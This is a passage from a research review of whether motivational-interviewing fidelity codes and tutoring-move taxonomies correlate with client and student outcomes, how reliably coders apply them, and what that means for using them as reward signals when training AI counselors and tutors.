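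*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) is the most complete review so far, with 62 studies. It separates simple analyses, which treat every patient as independent, from hierarchical ones, which account for which therapist treated each patient, because patients of the same therapist are all affected by that therapist's other strengths and weaknesses.

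| | Simple analyses | Hierarchical analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | .06, not significant | .04, not significant |
| Competence | .17 | .03, not significant |
| Integrity | .15 | .23 |

The competence figure of .17 favors fidelity monitoring, but it nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which therapist each patient saw. That may mean that competence ratings pick up something more general about a therapist, such as warmth. But the hierarchical competence studies included only 517 patients, against 4,082 in the simple ones, and the margin of error for the hierarchical estimate runs from −.15 to .21, so the true figure could still be .17.

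Integrity correlated with better outcomes in both kinds of analysis, at .15 across only four samples and .23 across only three. Researchers also defined it differently. Some combined adherence and competence and called the result integrity, while others combined them without using the term. Power and colleagues call the finding preliminary. A correlation of .23 is small by ordinary standards, but they point out that it would explain about 5% of the variance in outcome, roughly what other reviews attribute to differences between therapists and not far below the figures for empathy and the alliance.

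The relationship between competence and outcome also varied with the problem being treated. It was strongest for anxiety (.34) and negative for addiction, where MI began and where most MI research still takes place. The subgroups were small, so this pattern may not hold, but it is a reason to doubt that results from anxiety treatment would transfer to an AI counselor for drinkers.

*Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) found a significant but very small correlation, about .10, between adherence and client outcomes among children and adolescents, and none for competence.

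More adherence may also not always be better. Power and colleagues cite a study of drug counseling in which patients did better when the therapist followed the manual to a medium degree than when adherence was low or high. They cite another in which adherence mattered more when the alliance was weak. A training reward that gives credit for every adherent act treats the relationship as linear, so it would push a model past the best level of adherence if that level is in the middle.

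### Everyday practice and machine-coded samples

Most of the studies above come from clinical trials, whose therapists are not typical. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, studied two ordinary outpatient clinics in Stockholm that treat depression and anxiety with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on patterns of thought and behavior. Observers rated adherence in a recording of each patient's fifth session. To assess competence, the study had every therapist hold a full 45-minute session with an actor playing the same patient, who had panic attacks and depression, so that no therapist had an easier client.

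Patients improved a good deal, but neither the competence score nor adherence, as rated by observers, patients or therapists, was more than negligibly related to how much they improved. However, only 23 therapists treated the study's 85 patients, and about three quarters of those therapists passed the competence threshold. A study of that size could easily miss a correlation of .17.

Automatic coding makes larger studies possible. *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome* (Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to rate 845,953 therapist statements from 2,974 sessions at a university counseling center, where 48 therapists saw 610 clients. Therapists who used more open questions and reflections than their colleagues had clients whose symptoms fell more. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more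 open questions and reflections did not improve more than the others.

The second comparison matters more for a reward. Training makes the same counselor do more of something rather than replacing one counselor with another, so it resembles the comparison within a caseload. One possible reading of the result is that good therapists reflect often, but something else about them produces the better outcomes. Another is that reflections do help, but therapists reflect more with clients who are stuck, which would hide the benefit.

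Research on text counseling is reason for similar caution. Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, used a language model to code what therapists and clients wrote to each other. The combined message content correlated .46 with client satisfaction and .43 with engagement, but only .13 with change in depression scores. More supportive counseling went with better outcomes, but what counselors write seems far more closely related to whether clients like the service than to whether they recover. A developer who checked a code against satisfaction ratings would be badly misled about its value.

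### The client's part in the counselor's score

None of these correlations shows that the counselor's behavior caused the outcome, mainly because clients differ in how ready they are to change. Good MI is easier with someone who is already thinking of cutting down, and that person is also more likely to cut down whatever the counselor does.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 clients are ready to change and 100 are not. Whatever the counselor does, 60% of the ready clients and 20% of the unready ones will change their behavior. Counselors have high-scoring sessions with 80 of the ready clients and 40 of the unready ones.

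| | Ready clients | Unready clients | Changed their behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring sessions | 80 | 40 | 48 + 8 = 56 of 120 (47%) |
| Low-scoring sessions | 20 | 60 | 12 + 12 = 24 of 80 (30%) |

The counselors in this example have no effect on their clients, yet the score and the outcome correlate at .17, the same figure that Power and colleagues found for competence in the simple analyses. A hierarchical analysis would not remove this correlation, because it comes from differences between clients rather than between counselors.

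Some evidence suggests that clients influence the scores. Miller and Rose describe an analysis of 38 sessions in which MI-consistent remarks tended to precede change talk, but change talk also made further MI-consistent remarks more likely. In the counseling center data, Zhang and colleagues found that the same therapist received lower empathy ratings with clients who arrived with worse symptoms. The Stockholm researchers presumably hired an actor to keep differences between clients from affecting the scores.

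The bias can also run the other way. A good counselor who notices a client becoming resistant may use more reflections and take more care to say that the decision is the client's. High scores are then more common in sessions with the least promising clients, which can make a helpful technique look useless or even harmful. Since both biases probably operate at once, the pooled correlations could be too high or too low.

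Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the counselor's style at random, and they show that counselors can change what clients say. In a 1993 trial that Miller and Rose describe, the same counselors gave problem drinkers feedback while either confronting resistance or listening reflectively. Clients in the reflective condition produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. An earlier study had therapists switch between directive and reflective styles within a session, and clients' resistance rose and fell with the switches.

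For behavior, the most relevant experiment that Miller and Rose report compared three treatments for problem drinkers: motivational enhancement therapy, a short course that combines MI with feedback on the client's test results; nondirective counseling, which is empathic but does not steer; and a single feedback session. Heavy drinking fell most with motivational enhancement therapy, which suggests that steering adds something to empathy. But the trial compared whole treatments, so it does not show which of the counselor's moves were responsible, and a reward has to assign credit to moves.

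Training trials resemble the reward proposal more closely because they deliberately raise scores. In one trial with 140 clinicians, a workshop followed by feedback or coaching improved their MI skills, and their clients then produced more change talk. In another, clinicians who attended only a workshop believed they had learned the method, but recordings showed modest changes in their practice and none in how clients responded. As Miller and Rose describe them, neither trial tested whether clients' behavior changed afterwards.

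### How much a narrow range of skill could hide

Defenders of fidelity measures have a good explanation for the weak correlations. Trial organizers select, train and supervise therapists so that all of them do the treatment well, and if they all do, differences in skill cannot explain differences in outcome. Similarly, height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players. Magill and colleagues say that confrontation and unsolicited advice are rare in the trials they pooled, and Power and colleagues think the true effects may be larger in ordinary care for the same reason.

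There is a standard formula for the size of this effect. If R is the correlation among all practitioners, and the practitioners in the trial vary only a fraction u as much in skill (measured by the standard deviation), the correlation in the trial will be

r = uR ÷ √(1 − R² + u²R²)

A narrow range of therapist skill in a trial could easily make a moderate correlation between skill and outcomes look weak. If the true correlation is .30 and the trial's therapists vary half as much in skill as therapists in general, the trial would show a correlation of about .16. This calculation assumes that the relationship is linear and that outcomes vary equally at every level of skill.

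Small correlations grow roughly in proportion to the spread of skill, so if practitioners in general varied twice as much as those in the studies, the .11 correlation for MI-consistent style would rise to about .22. For the .03 correlation for the reflection-to-question ratio to reach .30, they would have to vary about ten times as much, which is hard to believe. Unreliable coding also weakens correlations, so correcting for it would raise all of these figures somewhat.

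*The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites work by Branson and colleagues on CBT, which found no steady relationship between therapists' competence and client outcomes. But the most competent 10% of therapists had the best results, and the least competent 10% had the worst.

If that pattern is general, fidelity scores would be most useful for training a model that starts out badly, such as one that lectures clients about their drinking. Raising it from the bottom of the scale to the middle could do more good than the trial correlations imply. But reinforcement would continue past the middle until the model scored higher than any therapist in these studies, and there are no data on client outcomes for scores that high.

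### From a whole session to one turn

Nearly all of this evidence is at the level of sessions or therapists. In the MI studies, researchers usually coded only the first or second session of a treatment and compared the totals with clients' behavior weeks or months later. A developer who wants to reward single turns has to assume that any relationship between these totals and outcomes also holds for individual turns.

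A link between session totals and client outcomes does not show that each counseling move helps. Suppose that counselors who make 15 reflections in a session have clients who drink less than the clients of counselors who make five. The difference may come from the counselor's attention, which produces both the reflections and the benefit. The totals would not show that the ninth reflection helped, or that a sixteenth would. They can reasonably be used to choose which counselors to supervise more closely, and they offer some guidance on the weights in a reward. The case for penalizing confrontation and unasked-for advice is stronger than the case for rewarding a high ratio of reflections to questions, though it rests on behaviors that the coders seldom saw.

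Amrhein's tapes show why timing matters. The sessions followed a manual that Miller had written. The therapist began with open-ended MI, presented feedback from the client's assessment, returned to MI, and finished by drawing up a plan for change and asking for commitment. For the 72% of clients who did well over the following year, commitment rose fairly steadily to the end. For the others, it dropped during the feedback, recovered, and fell back to zero when the therapist asked for a commitment. The two groups had not differed significantly in drug use or motivation at the start. Miller and Rose think that the clients in the second group were not ready and that a skillful counselor would have held back, which the manual did not allow. A code that depends only on the type of move would give the request for commitment the same reward in both groups.

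Researchers have measured the effect of individual turns, but only on what the client says next. In the most detailed example, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored 1,573 therapy sessions turn by turn. After a therapist's turn that showed empathy or explored the client's experience, clients disclosed slightly more about themselves and expressed more sadness and anxiety, and less enjoyment. The links were small, with standardized coefficients (on much the same scale as correlations) of at most .12. The sessions came from only 37 clients, and the data do not show whether those clients got better.

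The drop in enjoyment supports scoring the practitioner's move instead of the client's reaction, since a reward for cheerful replies would discourage these turns. It does not show that the turns did lasting good. Testing that would require choosing at random between two acceptable replies, many times over, and measuring how clients fared months later. An AI counselor makes such an experiment possible, but detecting a correlation of .02, the rough estimate above for the technical chain over a whole session, would take about 20,000 clients at the usual statistical standards. The effect of one turn is presumably much smaller, so detecting it would take even more.

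## Tutoring-move taxonomies and their link to learning

Researchers can find out fairly quickly whether a way of tutoring works, because a tutor can give a short test at the end of the lesson, while a counselor may have to wait months to learn whether a client has cut down on drinking. Researchers have had more trouble agreeing on what the tutoring moves are, and the value of any one move seems to depend a great deal on the student.

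### Where the categories come from

Early studies of human tutors described hints, explanations and feedback in general terms. Developers of intelligent tutoring systems, which are interactive teaching programs, had to define these moves exactly because a program can select only from options specified in advance. One such program, AutoTutor, talks with students in ordinary language and has a fixed set of moves that includes prompts and hints. Five of the seven categories in *PIVOT* are based partly on that work.

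Research on classroom talk added moves that get students to reason aloud, such as revoicing, in which the teacher rephrases a student's idea. TalkMoves is both a labeled collection of classroom dialogue and an application that shows teachers how often they use moves such as revoicing and pressing students for accuracy. Some classroom moves, such as coordinating who takes part in a discussion, don't apply to one-on-one tutoring.

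*Tutor Move Taxonomy*, a draft scheme from the National Tutoring Observatory at Cornell University, draws on all of this research. Two veteran teachers revised it while coding real sessions. It ranks 15 learning-support moves by how actively each engages the student, from asking the student to connect related concepts down to giving the answer. This ranking may or may not match how much the student learns. The Observatory hopes to discover from its data which patterns of moves produce learning, instead of deciding in advance what good tutoring is.

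### TutorMoments and PIVOT

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues built TutorMoments, a benchmark for AI tutors, starting from teachers' descriptions of tutoring sessions. They gave 27 experienced math teachers transcripts of real sessions with students in grades 2 to 7. The teachers marked moments where the tutor made an important choice, or should have, and described in their own words what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how it turned out. A language model split such descriptions into single actions and grouped them, and the researchers refined the groups until they were distinct.

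Most of the 13 resulting categories describe either scaffolding, which makes a problem more accessible to the student, or pushing for rigor, which makes the student do more of the thinking.

| Move in TutorMoments | Direction | The tutor… |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding or funneling questions | Scaffolding | asks leading questions that steer the student to one answer or next step |
| Breaking the problem into steps | Scaffolding | splits the task into smaller parts |
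| Explaining, modeling or co-solving | Scaffolding | explains an idea, works an example, or solves the problem with the student while doing much of the thinking |
| Alternative representations and analogies | Scaffolding | puts the problem in another form, such as a diagram or a real-world comparison |
| Hints, reminders and narrowing support | Scaffolding | recalls a rule or earlier work, highlights key information, or reduces the answer options |
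| Supplying answers, steps or corrections | Scaffolding | gives the result or fills in a step without teaching it |
| Prompting for explanation, justification or reasoning | Rigor | asks how the student got an answer or why it works |
| Withdrawing support | Rigor | steps back and lets the student work alone |
| Increasing complexity or challenge | Rigor | sets harder problems or moves to a more demanding topic |
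| Prompting self-assessment | Rigor | asks the student to check an answer, rate their confidence or find the error |
| Affirmations, check-ins and confirming answers | Neutral | praises, reassures, asks whether the student is comfortable, or confirms an answer |
| Transitioning | Neutral | goes on to the next problem or topic without adding challenge |
| Other | None | deals with logistics or technical trouble, or reads the problem aloud |

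PIVOT is designed to steer a language model toward a chosen move, so it needs fewer categories with clearer boundaries. It orders six of its seven categories by how much of the answer each one gives away.

| Move in PIVOT | Type | The tutor… |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Scaffolding | judges the student's answer and adds nothing further |
| Pump | Scaffolding | invites the student to say more, without narrowing what they might say |
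| Focusing | Scaffolding | asks the student to explain or justify part of their reasoning |
| Hint/Funnelling | Answer-revealing | narrows the possibilities with a clue, reminder or guided direction |
| Prompt | Answer-revealing | nearly completes the step and leaves a word, value or symbol for the student |
| Assertion | Answer-revealing | states the answer, fact, procedure or explanation |
| Metacognition | Reflection | asks about the student's confidence, confusion, strategy or understanding |

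In an invented example, Maya is solving 4x − 7 = 13. She subtracts 7 from 13 and writes 4x = 6. When the tutor asks about this, she explains that there was a 7, so she took it away. After the tutor's second reply, she says she should have added it, and stops. After the third, she reaches 4x = 20, then subtracts 4 and writes x = 16. After the fourth, she copies down the correct answer. The table codes the tutor's replies with PIVOT, which gives each reply a single label.

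| Reply | What the tutor writes | Code | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How did you get from 13 to 6?" | Focusing | Scaffolding |
| 2 | "Look at the sign in front of the 7. What would undo it?" | Hint/Funnelling | Answer-revealing |
| 3 | "So 13 plus 7 is?" | Prompt | Answer-revealing |
| 4 | "You need to divide by 4, so x is 5." | Assertion | Answer-revealing |
| 5 | "How sure are you about that last step?" | Metacognition | Reflection |

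The codes show that the tutor gave away a little more each time from the second reply to the fourth, but not that Maya made the same mistake twice. She subtracted the 7 and later subtracted the 4, which suggests that she doesn't know which operation undoes which. A tutor who noticed this would have worked on it, and would probably not have told her to divide. If she had merely slipped, "check that last step" would have been enough. The fourth reply gets the same code whether she was confused or had only slipped.

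### Differences from the MITI

The MITI is close to a common standard in motivational interviewing, but tutoring has no equivalent. *PIVOT* describes the lack of a shared taxonomy or labeled dataset as one of its main difficulties. Tutoring schemes even use the same words for different things. A "prompt" in *PIVOT* nearly gives the student the answer, while "prompting" in *Tutor Move Taxonomy* means asking an open question.

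The taxonomies also disagree about which moves are good. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) sorted tutors' messages into seven strategies and labeled each as high or low quality. The next table shows how three schemes treat the same four acts.

| What the tutor does | PIVOT | TutorMoments | Tutor CoPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how the student got the answer | Scaffolding | Rigor | High quality |
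| Confirms a correct answer | Scaffolding | Neutral | High quality |
| Asks a leading question | Answer-revealing | Scaffolding | High quality |
| States the answer | Answer-revealing | Scaffolding | Low quality |

A developer who read that good tutors scaffold, and then rewarded every scaffolding move in TutorMoments, would be rewarding the model for supplying answers.

Tutoring schemes also rarely set a threshold for competent practice. Zhang and colleagues report the share of moments that a tutor handled appropriately, but no pass mark. The human tutors in their transcripts would not be much help in setting one, since they handled 46% of the moments that called for scaffolding appropriately and 18% of those that called for rigor. (The researchers had asked teachers to look for ineffective tutoring, so those tutors are probably better than these figures suggest.)

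A more basic difference is that most MITI codes, such as Confront and Affirm, have the same value whoever the client is, while tutoring researchers have mostly had to make a move's value depend on what the student has just done. In *TACT* (2026), a scheme for an English tutor, the coder first classifies the student's latest turn, for example as a question or as an attempt that needs repair. The student's turn then influences which of 13 strategies the tutor chooses but does not determine it.

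A simpler method is to score a move only when there was an occasion for it. In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026), a language model looks for these occasions, such as a student's math error, and rates the tutor's response as effective or ineffective. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to praise and to responses to errors. Its rubric favors praise for effort over praise for results, as research on praise recommends. The rubric gave credit for "Great work" but not for "Doing an awesome job so far," though few middle school students would probably notice the difference.

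### The assistance dilemma

The value of a move varies with the student because both too little and too much help can hinder learning. A student who gets too little help gets stuck and may give up, while one who gets too much reaches the right answer without having to think. Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes it as a central dispute in the long argument between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery learning. LearnLab doesn't expect either side to turn out to be right, and holds that the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows.

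This is a serious problem for any reward that ranks moves in a fixed order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of students nearly know a method and 40% do not know it at all. The tutor can either ask the student to explain the method or explain it to the student. The table gives the points of learning that result from each move.

| The tutor… | Students who nearly know it (60%) | Students who don't (40%) | Average |
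|---|---|---|---|
| always asks | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| always explains | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| does whichever suits the student | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

A study comparing asking with explaining would correctly find that asking works better on average. A reward based on that study would teach a model to question every student, including the 40% who learn almost nothing that way. The model's students would learn more than if it always explained, but about 30% less than they could with a more adaptable tutor.

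According to Zhang and colleagues, existing benchmarks have this flaw. One uses a model that scores scaffolding higher than giving the answer, and another penalizes any reply that reveals the answer. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* adds that such benchmarks ignore the student's side of the conversation. They assume the student wants to work through the difficulty with the tutor, but a student who types "answer?" may not.

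TutorMoments is meant to score the choice of move instead. Zhang and colleagues took 260 moments that most teachers considered right for scaffolding and 260 that most considered right for rigor. For each moment, they gave a model the real transcript up to that point and had it write the tutor's next three replies, with another language model playing the student. They judged the three replies together because a strategy such as breaking a problem into steps often takes more than one turn to appear. A model got credit on a rigor moment if it pushed for rigor at some point without over-scaffolding (giving more help than the situation needed).

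When the prompt only told seven language models to use what they knew about great tutoring, they succeeded on 2% to 22% of the rigor moments, depending on the model. A prompt that explained the trade-off raised the range to between 40% and 83%. However, a tutor that is told to look for rigor might simply push for it all the time.

To check for that, the researchers compared the mix of moves that a tutor used in the two kinds of moment. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

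D = Σ p(m) · log( p(m) ÷ q(m) )

Here p(m) is the share of move m in one kind of moment, q(m) is its share in the other, and the sum runs over all moves. The divergence is 0 for a tutor that uses the same mix of moves in both, as a model would if it always made the top move in a fixed ranking. Human tutors had a divergence of about 0.18, and GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt had 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on rigor moments with the fuller prompt, at 83%, but its divergence was about 0.18 under both prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might do well by combining scaffolding and rigor in every situation. They have not yet tested whether students learn more from tutors with higher scores.

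Developers can instead leave moves out of the reward, as Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) do in *The Assistance Dilemma*, where they train a tutor on a simulated student's test results. But a developer who wants the reward to include teachers' knowledge needs evidence about which moves help which students.

### Studies that link moves to learning

Some older evidence fits the dilemma well. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their requests to give the child just enough information to go on. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". In a 2001 study by Chi and colleagues, college students read a text about the heart with a tutor, and those who participated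 more actively in the conversation scored much higher on the test afterwards.

These findings have the same weakness as the correlations in counseling. Students who already understand the heart have more to say about it, so participation may be a sign of knowledge as much as a cause of it. Participation is also something the student does, so although the finding suggests that a tutor should get the student talking, it does not show which tutoring move would do that.

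Tutors, like counselors, react to the other person. They probably explain more to students who are lost, which would make explaining look harmful. They also tend to ask for a justification when the student has got something right, which would make asking look better than it is. Teachers in the TutorMoments study gave this sort of reason for pushing for rigor.

Large datasets have not settled which tutoring moves go with learning. Thomas and colleagues call this an open research problem, and Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Use and Effectiveness of Math Tutoring Practices*, say that evidence on which moves matter is mostly lacking. In the university course that Lee and colleagues studied, the AI tutor gave hints so rarely that it was hard to tell from the exam results whether they helped.

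The evidence for tutoring as a whole is much stronger. SCALE, a Stanford research initiative, cites a 2026 synthesis in which tutoring raised student achievement by an average of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations. But human tutors also give students extra time and attention and expect them to turn up, and a reward for tutoring moves would reproduce none of this.

### A trial that changed what tutors wrote

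The most informative experiment is the randomized trial of Tutor CoPilot, which Wang and colleagues ran in spring 2024 with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors work with students by text chat. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button in the chat window, and GPT-4 suggests three replies, each using a different strategy, such as a hint or a simpler question. The tutor can edit them, ask for others or ignore them. The researchers drew on recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about how to respond to errors when they wrote GPT-4's instructions.

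The company randomly gave half of 900 tutors access to the tool, and 783 of the 900 held sessions in the study. They taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, all from one school district in the southern United States, over 4,136 sessions. The researchers randomized tutors because students got whichever tutor was free when they logged in, so the same student could have a tutor with the tool one day and a tutor without it the next.

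Each lesson ended with an exit ticket, a short test that students had to pass before moving on. Students passed in 62% of sessions when tutors lacked the tool and 66% when tutors had access to it. Students of the tutors the company had rated lowest gained most, from 56% to 65%. Tutors with access often did not use the tool, and Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 points. Together with the 4-point difference between the groups, this estimate implies that tutors with access used the tool in a little under a third of sessions.

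Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to label the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask a student to explain and about 10% less likely to offer generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" They also asked slightly more guiding questions. Wang and colleagues reported in the abstract of an earlier version that these tutors gave away the answer less often, but that difference is not statistically significant in the revised analysis.

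These shifts are small in absolute terms. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and about 3% of those, or somewhat under two, asked the student to explain. A 10% increase adds roughly one such request every six sessions, which seems unlikely to account for four more passes in every hundred sessions. The tool may instead have improved the timing and wording of moves that tutors would have made anyway. In interviews, tutors praised its well-phrased explanations of points such as the difference between the mean and the median. Move codes would miss better wording, because a clear explanation and a muddled one would get the same code.

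The trial is therefore good evidence for giving novice tutors expert suggestions, but much weaker evidence for any ranking of moves. Wang and colleagues state that they measured the effect of offering a bundle of strategies, from which tutors chose using their own knowledge of the student. Tutors in the treatment group also received extra training on the tool, though the researchers think this mattered little because every tutor had already learned similar methods.

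The trial also did not show that the gains lasted, because students took the exit ticket at the end of the same session. End-of-year math scores did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising after seven weeks in which most students seldom met a tutor with the tool. Wang and colleagues used the link between exit tickets and test scores in an earlier year to estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect of tutoring itself.

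One null result bears on the choice of reward. Students rated their sessions and tutors about the same whether or not the tutor had the tool, so a model that learned from those ratings would have had no reason to adopt the better practice. (The ratings already averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.)

### Trials of feedback to teachers

Research on automated feedback to teachers comes closer to testing one move at a time. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?*, focused on uptake, in which a teacher builds on what a student has said, for example with a follow-up question. Earlier work found that an automatic measure of uptake correlated with the quality of instruction and with student satisfaction in three settings, including text-based tutoring.

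The trial took place in a free online programming course with 1,136 volunteer instructors, each of whom taught a weekly section of about ten students. Software transcribed every section and gave the instructor a report on their uptake a few days later. All the instructors could see their reports, so the researchers randomly chose half of them to get a weekly email reminder to look. Of the reminded instructors, 71% opened at least one report, compared with 18% of the others.

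Reminders raised uptake by 0.6 instances an hour, or 7%, and opening the report raised it by an estimated 13%. Instructors also asked more questions but did not repeat students' words more often, which would have been an easy way to look responsive. The effect peaked in the third week.

The course had no final test, so the evidence on learning is thin. Students whose instructors opened the report completed about 7% more of the second of three optional assignments, but this difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance. Neither the third assignment nor attendance showed a significant change. The feedback changed a specific move, but the trial can't show whether students learned more programming as a result. The number of questions rose along with uptake, so even a clear gain in learning could have come from either change.

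In *Improving Teachers’ Questioning Quality through Automated Feedback*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues tested automated feedback in ordinary classrooms with 523 math and science teachers in Utah. The feedback covered focusing questions, which press students to explain and reflect, much like the Focusing category in PIVOT. Demszky and Liu report that it did not affect other teaching practices, so the study is a fairly clean test of whether feedback can change teachers' use of one kind of question, but a much less direct test of whether such questions help students learn. In interviews with 13 of the teachers, some valued the chance to reflect, while others doubted the accuracy of the reports or had no time for them. A pilot study of the TalkMoves application found no significant effect on teachers' later practice.

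Bernado and colleagues have begun a trial of TutorCoach, a program that emails tutors a recommended move each week. One group starts with three weeks on building rapport, such as using the student's name, and another with three weeks on math fluency, such as writing on the whiteboard and explaining reasoning. These groups then alternate, while a third receives a placebo. The design separates two families of moves, but each family contains several. The early outcome is how much people talk, which the researchers treat as a measure of engagement. They expect AI tutors to allow the finest control over which move a student receives and to let researchers estimate effects turn by turn.

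## How far coders agree, people and machines

A fidelity score can guide training only if it depends mainly on what the counselor or tutor said, not on who coded it. Researchers check this by having two or more people code the same material independently and measuring their agreement, called inter-rater reliability. In published studies, agreement ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance. It depends heavily on whether researchers compare the coders' totals for a session or their codes for each utterance. A reward for single turns needs agreement on the utterances.

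### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Percent agreement is the obvious measure, but it flatters coders when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each label 2 of 100 utterances as Confront, but never the same two. They agree on 96% of the utterances without agreeing on a single confrontation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of utterances on which the coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree if each assigned each label as often as they did, but at random. Here Po is .96 and Pe is .02 × .02 + .98 × .98, or .9608, so kappa is about −.02. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two coders.

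For behavior counts and 1-to-5 ratings, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In one common version, every coder scores every session, and the coders stand for a larger pool of people who might have done the job:

ICC = V(sessions) ÷ (V(sessions) + V(coders) + V(error))

V(sessions) is the variance that comes from real differences between sessions, V(coders) comes from some coders scoring consistently higher than others, and V(error) is everything else. If these are 6, 1 and 3, the ICC is .60. If V(sessions) were a quarter as large and the other two stayed the same, the ICC would be 1.5 ÷ 5.5, or .27. A low ICC can therefore mean that the coders were careless or that the sessions were much alike.

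MI researchers usually describe ICCs with Cicchetti's 1994 bands, in which below .40 is poor, .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, and .75 or more excellent. Other fields use other bands. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), a study of labels for tutoring moves, cites one guide in which a kappa of .61 to .80 is "substantial" and a stricter one in which .80 to .90 is "strong". A kappa of .79 is therefore excellent by Cicchetti's bands, substantial by the first guide, and just below strong by the second.

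### Agreement on session totals

The MITI 4's developers reported a test in 2016 with four undergraduate raters and 50 recordings. Agreement was good to excellent except for Emphasizing Autonomy, the adherent code that matters most in MI theory, and the percentage of complex reflections, one of the two reflection measures with a threshold.

*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement figures for every code in version 4.2.1 of the MITI. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learned the MITI from the manual and 20 example transcripts, practiced on 30 more, and then coded 100 transcripts without knowing who or what had written the counselor's lines. A language model had written those lines in most of the transcripts, so the material resembles what a training reward would have to score.

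| Measure | ICC | Percent agreement | Times coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating Change Talk | .87 | 67% | – |
| Softening Sustain Talk | .86 | 66% | – |
| Partnership | .86 | 68% | – |
| Empathy | .90 | 71% | – |
| Confront | .99 | 91% | 329 |
| Question | .99 | 61% | 1,436 |
| Complex Reflection | .94 | 56% | 1,038 |
| Affirm | .90 | 72% | 176 |
| Simple Reflection | .89 | 58% | 491 |
| Persuade with Permission | .87 | 78% | 208 |
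| Emphasizing Autonomy | .83 | 98% | 8 |
| Persuade | .74 | 84% | 148 |
| Giving Information | .55 | 86% | 68 |
| Seeking Collaboration | .42 | 77% | 85 |

These figures are good overall, but the sample partly explains them. Jha and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro play a paternalistic, impatient counselor in 15 of the transcripts so that the coders would have some bad MI to find. The models playing ordinary counselors hardly ever confronted anyone, so nearly all of the 329 confrontations must come from those 15. Such confrontations are easy to spot, and the contrast between the two kinds of transcript pushes the ICC toward 1. Agreement was weakest on Seeking Collaboration, one of the three MI-adherent codes that a developer would naturally want to reward.

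An older study, *Assessing the Integrity of Motivational Interviewing Interventions* (Moyers, Martin and colleagues, 2003), had no such contrast. Two graduate students with 40 hours of training used the MISC to code 50 recordings of counselors talking to smokers, and the counselors rarely did anything that MI discourages. The ICC for Confront was 0, because whenever one coder heard a confrontation, the other did not. The ICC for advice given without permission was .03.

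That study's abstract reports good to excellent agreement for 75% of the global ratings and 44% of the behavior counts, but its tables show lower agreement. Only 7 of the 12 global ratings reach .60, and the 75% is correct only if ratings with fair agreement are included. Of the 30 behavior counts with reported agreement, 11 reach .60. Agreement was higher for combined totals than for most of their components, at .81 for all MI-consistent acts and .51 for all MI-inconsistent ones.

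This is awkward for a training reward because the outcome studies support penalizing confrontation and unasked-for advice more strongly than rewarding extra reflections, and coders in ordinary trials have the least practice recognizing confrontation and unasked-for advice. The transcripts from Jha and colleagues suggest that people agree easily on blatant cases, but a model that has already learned to avoid those would mostly produce less obvious ones.

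Agreement on the global scores has been less dependable than the table suggests. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* (Chinman, Ebener and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial at 29 Boys and Girls Club sites around Los Angeles, where staff used MI to deliver an alcohol and drug prevention program. Eight observers rated 16 videotaped sessions with an earlier version of the MITI, and the researchers compared their ratings with the program trainer's. The behavior counts matched well, with alphas from .88 to .93, but the five global ratings matched so poorly that the researchers dropped them and judged the quality of MI from the counts alone.

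*Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* reports a similar split in weight-loss consultations. The ICC was .83 for simple reflections but .33 for MI spirit, .34 for evocation (drawing out the client's own reasons) and .37 for collaboration. These ICCs are for the average of two coders' ratings. For a single coder, the ICC for MI spirit would be about .20.

Only the global scores let a coder mark a counselor down for steering the client the wrong way, as in the role-play with Denise. They are the hardest part of the MITI to satisfy mechanically, and also the part on which coders agreed least in these two studies. A developer who rewarded only the counts because they seemed safer would lose this check.

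### Agreement on single utterances

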